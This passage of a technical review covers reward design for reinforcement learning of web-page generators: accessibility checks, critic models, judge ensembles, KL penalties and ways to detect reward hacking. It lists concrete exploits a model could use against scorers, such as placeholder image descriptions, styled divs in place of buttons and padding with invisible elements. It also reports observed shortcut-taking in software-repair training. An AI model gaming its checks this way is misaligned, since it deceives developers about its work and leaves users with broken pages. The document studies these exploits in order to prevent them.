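| GPT-4.1 | 29 | about 106 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | about 140 | 0.29 |

The trained model's pages had about 10% fewer elements, so omitting elements explains little of the 64% drop in weighted violations. GPT-4.1's rating of the pages' appearance, which wasn't part of the reward, stayed at 3.6 out of 5.

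Much of the improvement came from one easy repair, adding landmarks. These are labelled regions, such as the navigation and the main content, that screen reader users can jump between. Axe-core counts every piece of content outside a landmark as a violation, so wrapping the content in a single "main" element can remove dozens at once. The number of affected elements fell by 1,432, and missing landmarks account for 898 of that drop. The change helps screen reader users, but harder problems improved less. Low-contrast elements fell from 702 to 418, and critical violations from 40 to 24.

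Axe-core supplied both the reward and the test results, so those results show that the model learned to pass axe-core's checks, but not whether its pages work with a keyboard.

The formula would also need adjusting for a model that writes longer pages. Claude Sonnet 4's pages average 41 weighted violations, which would mean a 4.1-point deduction from a maximum score of 2. Most of its pages would presumably score zero, so GRPO would have few differences in reward to learn from.

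### Training a critic

A model can judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether an error message explains the error. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to detect violations of 19 design principles, five of them from WCAG. They took about 10,000 generated pages, had a larger model insert one to three faults into each, and kept a fault only if the larger model could confirm it afterwards. The critic's reward was its F1 score for finding the inserted faults.

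| Accessibility principle | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast of controls | 0% | 64% |
| Correct element for its role | 58% | 92% |
| Size of click targets | 42% | 84% |
| Declared language | 44% | 86% |
| Errors described in text | 31% | 89% |

Across all 19 principles, F1 rose from 36% to 84%. The critic was right about 94% of the faults it reported but found only 76% of those present. The styled div falls under the second row, so this critic can penalize a fault that leaves the screenshot unchanged.

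These figures measure agreement with a larger model on artificial faults, and nobody has checked the labels by hand. The check on inserted faults may also have biased the data, because it tested whether each fault was perceptible on the rendered page, and a div that perfectly imitates a button is not. Mehta and colleagues deliberately left out keyboard navigation and focus, which can only be tested on a running page. They suggest using the critic as a reward but haven't tried it, so we don't know how accurate it would remain when a model is trained against it.

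Another option is to let the judge read the accessibility tree. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) trains a model to write small forms for tasks such as changing a flight. Its judge receives the code and an ARIA snapshot, which is a text version of the rendered page's roles, names and structure. A div styled to look like a button wouldn't be listed as a button in the snapshot.

The first version of this reward gave high scores to some forms whose controls didn't work. Claude Opus 5 compared the scores with whether a simulated user could complete the task, then revised the reward in two rounds, adding checks on icons and accessibility. Training with the final reward raised average task success from 27.7% to 36.0%. This gain can't be attributed to the accessibility checks, because the revisions also changed how the reward treated submitted data and different kinds of failure.

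### How a model could game the count

Take a page with four images and no other faults, and score it with Yoon and colleagues' formula.

| What the model writes | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four images without descriptions | 4 critical | 0.4 |
| Three accurate descriptions, one missing | 1 critical | 1.6 |
| Four accurate descriptions | 0 | 2.0 |
| The word "image" as every description | 0 | 2.0 |
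| Every image marked as decoration | 0 | 2.0 |
| No images at all | 0 | 2.0 |

A page with four images, three described well and one missing a description, scores below a page with no images. Accurate descriptions for all four score no higher than the word "image" repeated four times, and they take more tokens. Fathallah and colleagues include the description "image" in their sample page as a fault that checkers miss, since a checker can confirm that a description exists but not that it means anything.

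Some repairs would remove a violation but make the page less accessible. For example, a button that contains only an icon and has no name is a violation. The model could add a name, or it could replace the button with a styled div. The div would pass because axe-core has no rule that flags an element just for responding to clicks, but keyboard users could no longer reach the control.

The inaccessibility rate divides weighted violations by the number of elements, which makes deletion less attractive but rewards padding. A page with 47 elements and 18 weighted violations has a rate of 0.38. Adding 47 invisible, empty elements lowers the rate to 0.19 without making the page more accessible.

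All of these tricks are predictions, and Yoon and colleagues don't report any of them. Their model didn't learn to produce an almost empty page, the simplest trick, even though the reward formula doesn't measure whether the page fulfils the brief. The KL penalty may have helped prevent this.

The nearest observed case involves prompting, not reward training. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to make existing pages more accessible, violations fell from 5.34 to 1.68 per page, but only 0.5% of the results closely matched the intended design. They counted an SSIM above 0.9 as a match, and small layout shifts can push a page below that threshold, so the low match rate doesn't prove that GPT-5 removed content. It does show that violations can fall while the page changes substantially. A model they fine-tuned on hand-corrected pages reached 0.21 violations per page and kept the design in about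 90% of cases.

A reward can close the easiest loopholes by checking that the elements the brief asks for are present both on the screen and in the accessibility tree. Zheng and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well each description matched its image. A reward based on that measure would penalize a description that says only "image", but a model trained against it might learn to write descriptions that score well with CLIP and are less useful to a blind reader. Keyboard rules like Ge and colleagues' are harder to satisfy with markup alone, but a model could avoid the penalty for breaking a rule about dialogs by no longer writing dialogs.

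## Combining checks and judges into one reward

A training system may run a build check, a click test, an accessibility checker and a visual judge on every page, but GRPO needs a single reward for each page. How the scores are combined determines whether a good score on one test can offset a bad score on another.

### Sum, gate or minimum

Suppose looks have a weight of 0.6 and function has a weight of 0.4. A beautiful page on which nothing works scores 0.95 for looks and 0 for function, so its reward is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.57. A plain page that mostly works scores 0.5 for looks and 0.6 for function, so its reward is 0.54, which is lower than the broken page's.

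| Page | Looks | Function | Weighted sum | Sum with a gate | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful, nothing works | 0.95 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
| Beautiful, one button in ten works | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.1 |
| Plain, mostly works | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.5 |

A gate for unresponsive pages, like CogEvol's, ranks the plain page above the unresponsive one. But the page in the second row still passes, even though only one of its buttons works. Developers could require at least half the controls to work, but early in training every page in a group might then score zero.

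Using the lower of the two scores as the reward ranks all three pages sensibly, because good looks can't make up for poor function. But improving the higher score earns nothing. If the plain page's function score rose from 0.6 to 1, its reward would still be 0.5. The scores also need comparable scales. If a strict visual judge rarely gives more than 0.6 and most pages get 0.9 on the click test, the reward is in effect the visual judge's score.

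Changing the weights is less reliable because the weight needed depends on the pages' scores. The plain page would rank above the dead one with a function weight above 0.43, but if the plain page scored only 0.3 for function, the weight would have to be above 0.6.

The weights can also be misleading under GRPO, which responds only to differences within a group. Suppose the standard deviation within a group is 0.05 for looks scores and 0.3 for function scores. Multiplying these by their weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.03 and 0.12, so function has four times the influence despite its smaller weight. Once nearly every page works, the function scores hardly differ, and the same formula mostly rewards looks.

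### Adding a looks score to a function test

*WebGrader* (Chen, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares four rewards with the same starting model, briefs and training settings. Its own reward is a weighted sum, with 0.7 for function and 0.3 for looks. A page that fails every function test can get at most 0.3, so any page that passes more than 43% of its tests scores higher, even if it gets nothing for looks.

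WebGrader scores how well a page functions. Before looking at the page, it lists what a user should be able to do according to the brief. It then writes and runs a browser script for each item, and a model judges the recorded evidence. The basic script in the table works the same way but lacks later improvements.

| Reward | Looks (1 to 5) | Function, tested by a GUI agent | Browser tests passed |
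|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 2.19 | 33.6% | 25.6% |
| GUI agent | 3.15 | 42.0% | 33.9% |
| GUI agent and looks | 3.43 | 42.7% | 29.3% |
| Basic script and looks | 3.46 | 44.1% | 33.5% |
| WebGrader and looks | 3.48 | 52.0% | 39.9% |

On the first benchmark, adding an appearance score to the GUI agent's reward made the pages look better and did not seem to make them work less well. On the second, which uses fixed browser tests on 250 other tasks, the pass rate fell by 4.5 points. The table lists one training run per reward, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

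Replacing the basic script with WebGrader raised both function measures by 6 to 8 points and left appearance almost unchanged. A more accurate function score therefore helped even though appearance still counted toward the summed reward.

A combined score also needs a rule for inconclusive tests. If a page lacks two of five requested features and the scorer skips their tests, the page gets 3/3 instead of 3/5. WebGrader avoids this by counting a missing control as a failure and skipping a test only when the tester is at fault. During training, 2,159 of 12,124 verdicts were inconclusive, and in 1,784 of those the page lacked what the test needed. Counting the remaining 375 as failures too would have changed which page ranked first in only 3% of groups.

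### WebCoder's gates and checklist

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebCoder*, use a gated sum. Their 27-billion-parameter model, published in October 2026, works as an agent that edits a project over many steps and can look at screenshots of it along the way. The reward scores the finished project:

R = G × (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ)

Each v is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the project meets one checklist requirement, and the weights w add up to 1. G is 1 if the project builds, the scoring program can find the page to open, and the page renders in a browser. Otherwise G is 0.

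Scores computed by a program make up 0.6 of the reward, and the other 0.4 comes from a vision-language judge, GLM-5V-Turbo, which grades a screenshot. For copying tasks, the program compares the page's pixels with the target. For written briefs, it searches the DOM for keywords from the required sections and counts items, while the judge's grade combines design (0.38), content (0.26), functionality (0.18) and clean rendering (0.18). A project that runs out of time loses another 0.1.

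Suppose a page has 90% of the required content, and the judge gives it 1 for design, 0.75 for content, 0.5 for functionality and 1 for rendering. The judge's total is 0.845, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.845 = 0.88.

The reward is computed without clicking any buttons. The paper's introduction mentions evaluating interaction outcomes, but its appendix explains that the judge rates functionality from visual cues. A page whose buttons don't work can therefore pass all three gates and score 1. Even if the judge correctly guessed that nothing worked, the page would lose only 0.4 × 0.18 = 0.072.

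Dou and colleagues also estimate progress during the work, but they don't add that estimate to the reward. They use it to shift credit between the stages of a single attempt. These shifts cancel out over the attempt, so a model can't make one attempt score higher than another by inflating the estimate. Removing this step lowered the average score on Vision2Web, a benchmark of multi-page sites, from 62.4 to 52.6.

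### Whether WebCoder's judge separates the pages

A judge's random error has to be small compared with the differences between pages in a group. Dou and colleagues had the judge grade the same screenshots repeatedly and found a standard deviation of 0.074. Taking the median of three grades reduced this to 0.019, or about 0.008 after multiplying by the judge's weight of 0.4. Rewards within a group had a standard deviation of 0.078, about ten times as large.

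That is good evidence that random judging errors don't drive the training. But the 0.078 is the spread of the whole reward, most of which comes from the program's scores. If the judge gave every page in a group the same grade, the ratio could still be ten to one.

In their own example, two copies of the same design got rewards of 0.952 and 0.765. The pixel scores were 0.920 and 0.659, which accounts for 0.157 of the 0.187 difference. The judge contributed only 0.03, by taking a quarter off the worse page's grade for visual fidelity. These numbers imply that it gave that page full marks for layout, although the page was about 18% too long and had a distorted picture of a phone. They would need to report the spread of the judge's grades separately from the pixel scores to show that the judge distinguishes between pages.

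### What WebCoder's results show about the reward

The trained model's pages worked better even though the reward didn't include a click test. On Webdev-Bench, the team's own benchmark of 40 tasks, another model operates the applications. The interaction score rose from 79.8 to 90.8, and the share of requirements fully met rose from 64.8% to 72.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 fully met 65.1%. The starting model was already good at writing interactive code, and the published training curves end at step 29, which may have been too early for the model to exploit the lack of a click test.

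On Vision2Web, the average of the visual and functional scores rose from 41.1 to 62.4. Much of this gain came from more projects starting successfully (80.3%, up from 48.5%), since projects that don't start score zero. If the tests are spread evenly across tasks, dividing the functional scores by these shares gives the functional score among projects that started, which was about 94% before training and 84% after. By this estimate, the functional gain came entirely from getting more projects to run, which is what the gate rewards. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that function got worse, because the additional projects may have been harder.

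People comparing screenshots preferred the trained model on 13 of the 40 Webdev-Bench tasks and the starting model on 10, with 17 ties. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Dou and colleagues varied their training method but not the reward, so these results don't show what the gates or the 0.6 to 0.4 split contributed.

### Several judges for the same question

In an ensemble, several judges answer the same question, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly passes a dead page 30% of the time and wrongly fails a working page 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, three judges perform as follows.

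| Rule | Dead page passes | Working page fails |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 30% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass it | 2.7% | 27.1% |

If all three judges make the same mistakes, every row shows 30% and 10%. Real judges fall somewhere in between. Even 2.7% may not be safe, because the pages that fool all three judges get the full reward and training makes them more common.

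Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges an ensemble is worth:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, ten are equivalent to 1.8, and no number of judges is equivalent to more than 2.

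An error that all the judges share can't be detected from their scores alone. If every judge overrates a page by 0.2, the scores are the same as if the page really were 0.2 better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so agreement doesn't prove that the scores are accurate. Detecting a shared error requires an outside measurement or extra assumptions.

### What ensembles have achieved

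The first experiments used reward models, which learn from people's choices between two texts. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues argued that ensembles of these models reduce reward hacking effectively. Their evidence came from synthetic preference labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. Ensembles of five reward models resisted hacking better than single models, especially when the members came from different language models. Members built from the same language model tended to overrate the same answers.

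Even the more varied ensembles had shared weaknesses. Models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Chat models overused formulaic answer formats.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found that combining the scores by taking their minimum worked worse than using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. Every score estimated the same property, so the minimum mostly selected the score of whichever model tended to score lowest. Looks and function are different properties, so this result doesn't count against using the minimum to combine their scores.

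*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result. It trained a model on school mathematics problems, with other models judging its solutions. Several judges gave a smoother reward than one, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising, because the model had found tricks that worked on all the judges.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of n unbiased reward models brings the trained model towards the best achievable result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many reward models. If the reward models share a bias, training converges on whatever their biased average rewards. Ensembles also often take more compute to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes.

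In image generation, the choice of the second signal mattered a lot. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained the image generator Janus-Pro-7B with different combinations of rewards. HPS predicts which pictures people prefer, GDino checks for the requested objects, and a third reward uses a vision-language model to check for unrealistic artifacts.

| Reward | Realism | Aesthetics |
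|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| HPS and artifact judge | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| All three | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training only on preferences predicted by HPS made pictures prettier but less realistic. Adding the object detector more than restored the lost realism, and adding the artifact judge instead raised realism about twice as much as the detector did. Using all three gave slightly less realism than using only HPS and the artifact judge. The deciding factor was whether one of the signals measured the property that was getting worse, though the artifact judge also reduced the gain in aesthetics.

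### Different evidence instead of more judges

None of the interface-generation studies discussed so far compares training against several judges that score the same aspect of a page with training against a single judge. WebCoder comes closest by taking the median of three grades, but the same model produces all three from the same screenshot. *CogEvol* uses separate judges, but they score different aspects, appearance and content. These studies therefore leave open whether an ensemble of different judges scoring the same aspect would help page generators.

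One screenshot judge and a click test should work better together than three screenshot judges. A dead button can look exactly like a working one, so the judges will probably all miss it, however differently they were trained. A click test fails for other reasons, such as clicking in the wrong place. If a judge wrongly passes 30% of pages with dead buttons, a click test wrongly passes 10%, and their errors are independent, then requiring both to pass lets through 3% of those pages. Afrin and Shihab similarly recommend that the outside measurements used to expose shared errors come from different mechanisms, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

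Chen and colleagues describe a web app with a planted fault. When the script tries to add a record, the page displays a success message, but the table still has four rows. A judge that sees only the message could easily pass the page, while counting the rows exposes the fault.

Checks and judges that use different kinds of evidence can still make the same errors. For example, a button that only changes colour could fool both a screenshot judge and a script that looks for any change.

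How to combine a check with a judge depends on whether they measure the same property. If a click test and a judge both assess whether search works, requiring both to pass makes a false pass less likely. But adding a score for function to a score for appearance lets the model offset a loss in one with a gain in the other, which may be why the appearance score lowered the browser-test results in the WebGrader comparison.

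### Revising the reward

When someone finds a page that scores well but shouldn't, the reward needs revising. CogEvol's rules for slides went through five versions. The bad page should go into a fixed test set, along with pages that the current version already scores correctly, so that fixing one exploit doesn't open another.

Chen and colleagues used such a procedure before training began. They built 100 working sites and made copies with one planted fault each. Claude Opus 4.8 studied the tester's mistakes and proposed changes. The researchers accepted a change only if it improved the results on separate validation sites and broke nothing that had worked there. After three rounds, the tester caught 85% of the faults on a further set of test sites, up from 65%. The revised tester caught 39 faults that the original had missed but missed 7 that the original had caught, so passing the validation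 check doesn't guarantee that a revision has no new gaps.

Fixes can also interfere with each other as they accumulate. In one comparison, putting all the new rules into every prompt raised the tester's F1 only from 78.1 to 79.0, while selecting the rules that suited each page and resolving conflicts between them raised it to 92.5. The Qwen Team's longest judge prompt likewise did worse than the version before it.

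Scores from different versions aren't comparable. Suppose the old model scored 0.70 under version 3 and the new model scores 0.62 under version 4. If the old model gets only 0.55 under version 4, the new one is better by that measure. Developers therefore need to keep old models, or at least their pages, and rescore them. When the CogEvol team did this, it found that its larger model's games were far worse than the old scores had suggested. Developers also need to score all pages in a GRPO group with the same version, because otherwise the advantages partly measure the difference between versions.

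### Limiting drift from the starting model

A KL penalty can slow the spread of an unnoticed exploit. If training maximizes the reward minus λ times the KL divergence, the ideal solution multiplies each page's original probability by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a trick appears in 1 of every 10,000 pages from the starting model, and those pages score 0.3 higher than all the others.

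| Penalty λ | Pages with the trick at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 4% |
| 0.03 | 69% |

A modest change in the penalty can determine whether the model uses the trick rarely or in most of its outputs. GRPO rescales its rewards, so these values don't carry over directly to real settings such as the coefficient of 0.01 in *WebGrader*. A real training run may also stop long before it reaches the optimum.

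The penalty for moving away from the reference model restrains a much better page just as strongly as one that exploits the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the penalty complements a better reward, but it doesn't correct the reward's errors. After a revision to the reward, the reference model should come from before the exploit appeared, because otherwise the penalty would help preserve the exploit. The CogEvol team went back to an earlier checkpoint when it changed its reward.

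### Whether a fixed reward can last

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team argues that the scoring system has to keep developing along with the model, because "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow".

The best evidence comes from software repair. The team added a monitor that reads the commands in each attempt and penalizes shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. After each stretch of training, a reviewer model examined new attempts, and the team added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows results averaged over three benchmarks.

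| Training | Passed the tests with a shortcut | Passed without one | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the monitor | 28.6% | 40.2% | 68.8% |
| With the updated monitor | 0.6% | 60.5% | 61.1% |

Without the monitor, the test score could stay high while the share of legitimate solutions fell. A developer who looked only at total passes would have chosen the worse model.

This strongly supports monitoring, but it doesn't show that the monitor needed updating. The team compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so a good fixed monitor might have done nearly as well. The monitor was also used to identify shortcuts in these results, so any trick it misses is counted as a legitimate solution.

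In the team's results on web pages, the static judges encouraged ever longer code, but the interactive judge didn't. This is a reason to choose a judge with better evidence, but it doesn't prove that every judge eventually fails. The team lists developing the judge together with the model as future work.

The proof by Skalse and colleagues doesn't establish the claim either, because training may never find the harmful change they proved exists. But a reward that works now could fail with a stronger model, both because that model is more likely to find the change and because a judge that can tell bad pages from decent ones may not be able to tell decent pages from excellent ones.

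WebGrader shows that a fixed reward can work for a while. Chen and colleagues froze their tester before reinforcement learning, and the trained model also did better on browser tests that didn't come from the tester. The run had only 100 updates on an 8-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about longer training or stronger models. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same model for much longer, one against a frozen judge and one against a regularly updated judge, and have people try the pages from both.

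## Finding out whether a trained model has hacked its reward

Training pushes the reward up, so a finished model should score well on it whether its pages got better or it learned to fool the scorer. To tell which happened, a developer needs evidence from outside the reward. The table lists six steps for collecting this evidence, each of which can raise a false alarm.

| Step | Sign of hacking | Innocent explanation to rule out |
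|---|---|---|
| Keep a judge and a test set out of training | The reward rises but the outside score doesn't | The outside test covers a different task or is near its ceiling |
| Plot both scores over training | They rise together, then the outside score falls | Random variation between checkpoints |
| Break scores down by page type | One type gets worse while the average holds | Too few pages of that type, or a scorer that changed |
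| Track code length and layout habits | They grow and the outside score doesn't | Better pages need more code, or the habit predates training |
| Operate a sample by hand | High-scoring pages don't work | The starting model's pages failed just as often |
| Test the judge on pages broken on purpose | The score barely drops | The fault changes nothing for the user, or the judge's usual variation hides the drop |

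### Scoring a model with its own reward

*CogEvol* scores its benchmark of 500 interactive pages with the training reward, whose judge belongs to the same Qwen3.8 family as the base of the 27-billion-parameter model. None of the final model's 500 pages triggered the gate, compared with 19 of Claude Opus 4.8's and 13 of GPT-5.4's. Training against a gate should produce that result even if the model learned only to satisfy the probe. Claude still scored higher overall, 67.2 against the final model's 63.7, so the advantage of being trained against the scorer wasn't decisive.

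The same scorer is much better evidence about the model trained with the old reward. That model was not trained against the probe, so the collapse in its games' scores under re-scoring is convincing.

The CogEvol team re-scores every older model when the reward changes. It also compared the reward with human ratings and tested pages by hand. When people inspected 100 pairs of pages from two training recipes, they favoured the recipe that the reward had also scored higher. After finding the bug that sent models a template instead of a topic, the team began checking that all 500 pages had different titles, which is an easy way to catch a broken test.

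It also used public benchmarks. On the team's own slide test, CogEvol-27B scored 83.7, level with the best of six outside models. On PresentBench, which asks for slide decks based on source documents, it scored 50.5 and came last of four models, while the other three scored between 51.8 and 53.5. The drop in rank is worth investigating, but the two tests used different tasks and different comparison models, and the gaps in score are small.

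Tsai and colleagues present their WebUIProof harness as both a benchmark and a source of rewards. They reduce the overlap between the two uses by drawing on different briefs. Their general training prompts come from the training set of WebGen-Bench, while the benchmark starts from WebGen-Bench's test set and from WebDev Arena, a voting site. The benchmark also runs tests written in advance instead of tests proposed from the page.

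The comparison of the agent's verdicts with human verdicts included pages from the trained model. This matters because a judge can be accurate on ordinary pages but wrong about pages that training has shaped to score well with it. But a vision model reads the screen in both training and testing, so a fault that such models fail to detect could go undetected in both.

### When an outside benchmark misses the fault

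The CogEvol team also ran EE-Eval, a public benchmark for interactive explanations. It represents each page as a finite-state machine, a diagram of the page's possible states and the actions that link them. The score measures how closely this diagram resembles an expert-validated ideal, with weights of 0.4 for structure, 0.4 for meaning and 0.2 for whether the two diagrams have the same overall shape.

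The team used 127 computer science topics and added a plain browser check. A page passed only if it ran without errors while the browser blocked outside network access.

| Model | EE-Eval score | Pages without errors |
|---|---|---|
| CogEvol-27B, old reward | 57.96 | 116 of 127 |
| CogEvol-27B, new reward | 57.50 | 123 of 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, output limited to 10,000 tokens | 52.67 | 79 of 127 |
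| Claude Sonnet 4.6, limit raised to 32,000 tokens | 57.60 | 123 of 127 |

The hacked model scored slightly higher on EE-Eval than its repaired counterpart. One possible reason is that a language model extracts the diagram and may include a transition that the code describes but the browser never carries out. Another is that the topics call for explanations, while the old reward had mainly damaged games, so these particular pages may really have been about equally good.

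The browser check found 11 failures for one model and 4 for the other, a difference that could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.11). The check also misses buttons that do nothing, so a click test would be more direct. The team ran one on the new model, and all 118 pages with a standard control responded, but they did not report a matching count for the old-reward model.

A useful outside measure therefore has to include the kinds of page most at risk and has to operate them.

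### Human votes as the outside measure

Design Arena asks people to vote between two anonymous designs made from the same prompt. Further votes among the winners and losers produce a full ranking of four designs. When the site launched in August 2025, a team member posting as grace77 presented it in *Launch HN* as a benchmark "for aesthetics".

WebDev Arena uses the same blind format. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, it had collected roughly 492,000 votes on 106 models by mid-2026. That is about 9,300 comparisons per model, enough to estimate an average win rate to within about a percentage point. But more votes reduce only random error, and most voters could still miss the same fault.

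A vote records only which design someone chose, so a person who tried every button counts the same as one who glanced at both pages. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses more expert voters, 68 professional designers who cast 4,311 blind votes on designs for 33 client briefs. Its results page doesn't say whether they try the sites before voting. Contra Labs reports that scores from a written rubric correlate at 0.94 with the designers' ratings, but that correlation is across whole models, which are easier to rank than individual pages.

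People can make the same mistake as a screenshot judge. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team mentions that human raters tend to prefer visually impressive pages that don't work correctly. A rubric reduced this tendency, though the team doesn't say by how much.

Votes are good at exposing tricks that work only on model judges, such as padding the code, because voters don't see the code. They are much worse at exposing a game that looks beautiful but can't be played. Asking voters to complete a specific task on both pages before choosing would help. If a developer uses votes to decide which version of a model to keep, the votes become part of the selection and are no longer an outside measure.

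### Plotting the scores over training

An outside score at the end of training shows how good the model is, but not whether it was better earlier. Developers should therefore save checkpoints and run the outside test on each.

The Qwen Team did something similar for software repair, plotting all passes alongside the passes that used no known shortcut. In the run without the monitor, the share of legitimate passes fell sharply only late in training, so testing halfway through might not have revealed the problem.

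Tsai and colleagues' plots are less informative about reward hacking. The average reward and the vision score rose faster when the reward included interaction tests, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a cleaner training signal. But the vision score is the largest part of that reward, so neither curve is independent of the reward.

A small drop in a model's score on an outside test is weak evidence of reward hacking because it could be sampling noise. If the test has 100 pages and 70% of them work, the score has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 6.5 points, or somewhat less if both are tested on the same briefs. A decline that continues over several checkpoints is stronger evidence than one low score.

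Choosing the best checkpoint from such a plot also inflates its score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good, the one that scores highest by chance will look about 8.6 points better than it is. The final score should come from a second test set that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

### Breaking the scores down by page type

CogEvol's broken games barely affected its overall average, so developers need a separate score for each page type. Reward hacking is most likely to damage page types that depend on what the reward can't measure, such as games and multi-step forms when the reward is a screenshot score.

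Some page types may have too few examples to judge. CogEvol's benchmark has 197 simulations but only 18 code playgrounds. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two models has a standard error of 3 points for simulations and 10 for code playgrounds. The model trained on the old reward beat the one trained on the new reward by 5.5 points on code playgrounds, which could easily be due to chance.

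Checking many types also makes a false alarm more likely. If luck alone would produce a drop of a certain size in any one type 5% of the time, there is a 26% chance of seeing such a drop in at least one of six types. Before attributing a drop to the reward, a developer should test that type again on new briefs, using the same version of the scorer for both models.

Evaluators can also split scores by what each test checks. On Tsai and colleagues' general tasks, the model trained only on visual scores did slightly better than the combined-reward model on design tests (50.0% against 46.3%) and worse on function tests. We would expect this pattern if each model improved most at what its reward emphasized. But the published percentages imply only about 54 design tests, so the models differ by just two tests on design.

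### Tracking code length and layout habits

During training, a script can record the length of the styling and interaction code, the number of hidden elements and the number of event listeners on every page. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to inspect the pages for reward hacking, although none of them measures quality. The clearest example is the growth in code during training with the Qwen Team's static judges.

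Longer code may produce better pages. One test is to remove the styles and scripts that a page never uses, check that it still looks and works the same, and score it again. If the score falls, the judge was rewarding unused code.

Layout habits are worth counting too, as Yang and colleagues did with absolute positioning. Shadeed's *The web is losing its personality* lists signs of a page generated in one attempt, including small labels above headings, text filled with a colour gradient, blurry gradient blobs and shadows cut off at the edge. If a judge gives higher scores to pages with one of these features, that feature should become more common during training.

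A model could also have learned such habits from ordinary web pages, which were growing more alike long before models wrote them. *The Default Is Not a Design Decision* (hipuku, 2026) cites a 2021 study of websites from 2003 to 2019, which found that layouts became more similar after 2007 and that the average distance between sites fell by more than 30%. The habits therefore suggest that the reward caused them only if they become more common during reward training.

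### Pages that meet the brief and look alike

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, October 2026) measured how alike the designs of 15 models are. It used 80 tasks, each written in two versions that share a page type and goal but differ in industry and content.

One method scores how distinct two designs are by matching sections of the two pages and comparing their colours. A higher score means the designs are less alike. Changes in wording, icons and spacing have little effect on the score. Given one pair of designs that people called distinct and one pair that they didn't, the method gives the first pair the higher score 85% of the time.

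| Measure | Models | Human designers |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria from the brief met | 93.4% to 99.2% | 98.0% |
| Distinctness from other models' designs for the same brief | 0.592 | 0.764 |
| Distinctness between the two versions of a task | 0.581 | 0.902 |

The models met 97.2% of the criteria on average, but their designs resembled one another much more than they resembled the human designs. GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from other models' (0.646) but changed least between the two versions of a task (0.472), which suggests that the model has a strong style of its own.

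A checklist of criteria grades each page separately, so a hundred nearly identical pages can all get full marks. When models already meet almost every criterion, the scores also barely distinguish good pages from excellent ones.

Head-to-head votes have a similar limit, because voters compare two pages for one brief at a time and don't see a model repeat itself across briefs. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked 13th of 15 in distinctness from other models but fourth of 17 in Contra Labs' vote. Grok 4.7 ranked second in distinctness and 15th in the vote.

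The results don't establish that reward training caused the sameness, because Rusia and colleagues tested finished models and didn't compare them before and after reward training. They cite research on text that attributes sameness to alignment training, and other work that attributes it to the basic objective of predicting likely text. They also used default settings and never asked the models for variety, while the human designers could adapt examples from public design galleries.

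The human figure for the two versions of a task may also overstate how much a designer varies their work, because several designers contributed and the study doesn't measure how much any one of them repeats a design. All the researchers work for Kombai, which develops AI design tools and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

A developer could test whether a reward causes sameness by applying this measure to the same model before and after training. The test seems worthwhile because Pan and colleagues' slide model kept reusing a few templates when they trained it without a KL penalty.

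### Operating a sample by hand

Testing by hand works best when the sample mixes pages the model made from the same briefs before and after training, and the tester doesn't know which are which. Part of the sample should be random, to estimate how often pages fail. The rest should be the pages with the highest rewards, where successful tricks are most likely.

If 10% of a model's pages are dead, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If 2% are dead, the chance is only 45%. Finding no dead pages among 30 is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 10%.

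The tester should try to complete the brief's main task instead of rating the page's overall quality, since CogEvol's human rater gave some credit to pages that didn't respond at all. CogEvol's hand tests of complete courses used a better standard, which counted a page as fully usable only if its whole chain of interactions worked, and as unusable if testers couldn't enter it, its canvas was blank or its main function didn't work.

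Dead pages alone don't prove hacking, because the starting model may have produced just as many. An increase after training is stronger evidence. If the dead and working pages in the sample receive about the same reward, the reward has a loophole, even if the model hasn't exploited it yet.

### Breaking pages on purpose

The last step is to test the judge directly with planted faults, as Chen and colleagues did with their tester. In some copies of an interface, a developer might disconnect a button, empty a canvas or remove the labels from a form, each of which should lower the score. Other copies should contain changes that don't help users, such as a block of unused styling code or a comment that everything works, and these shouldn't raise the score.

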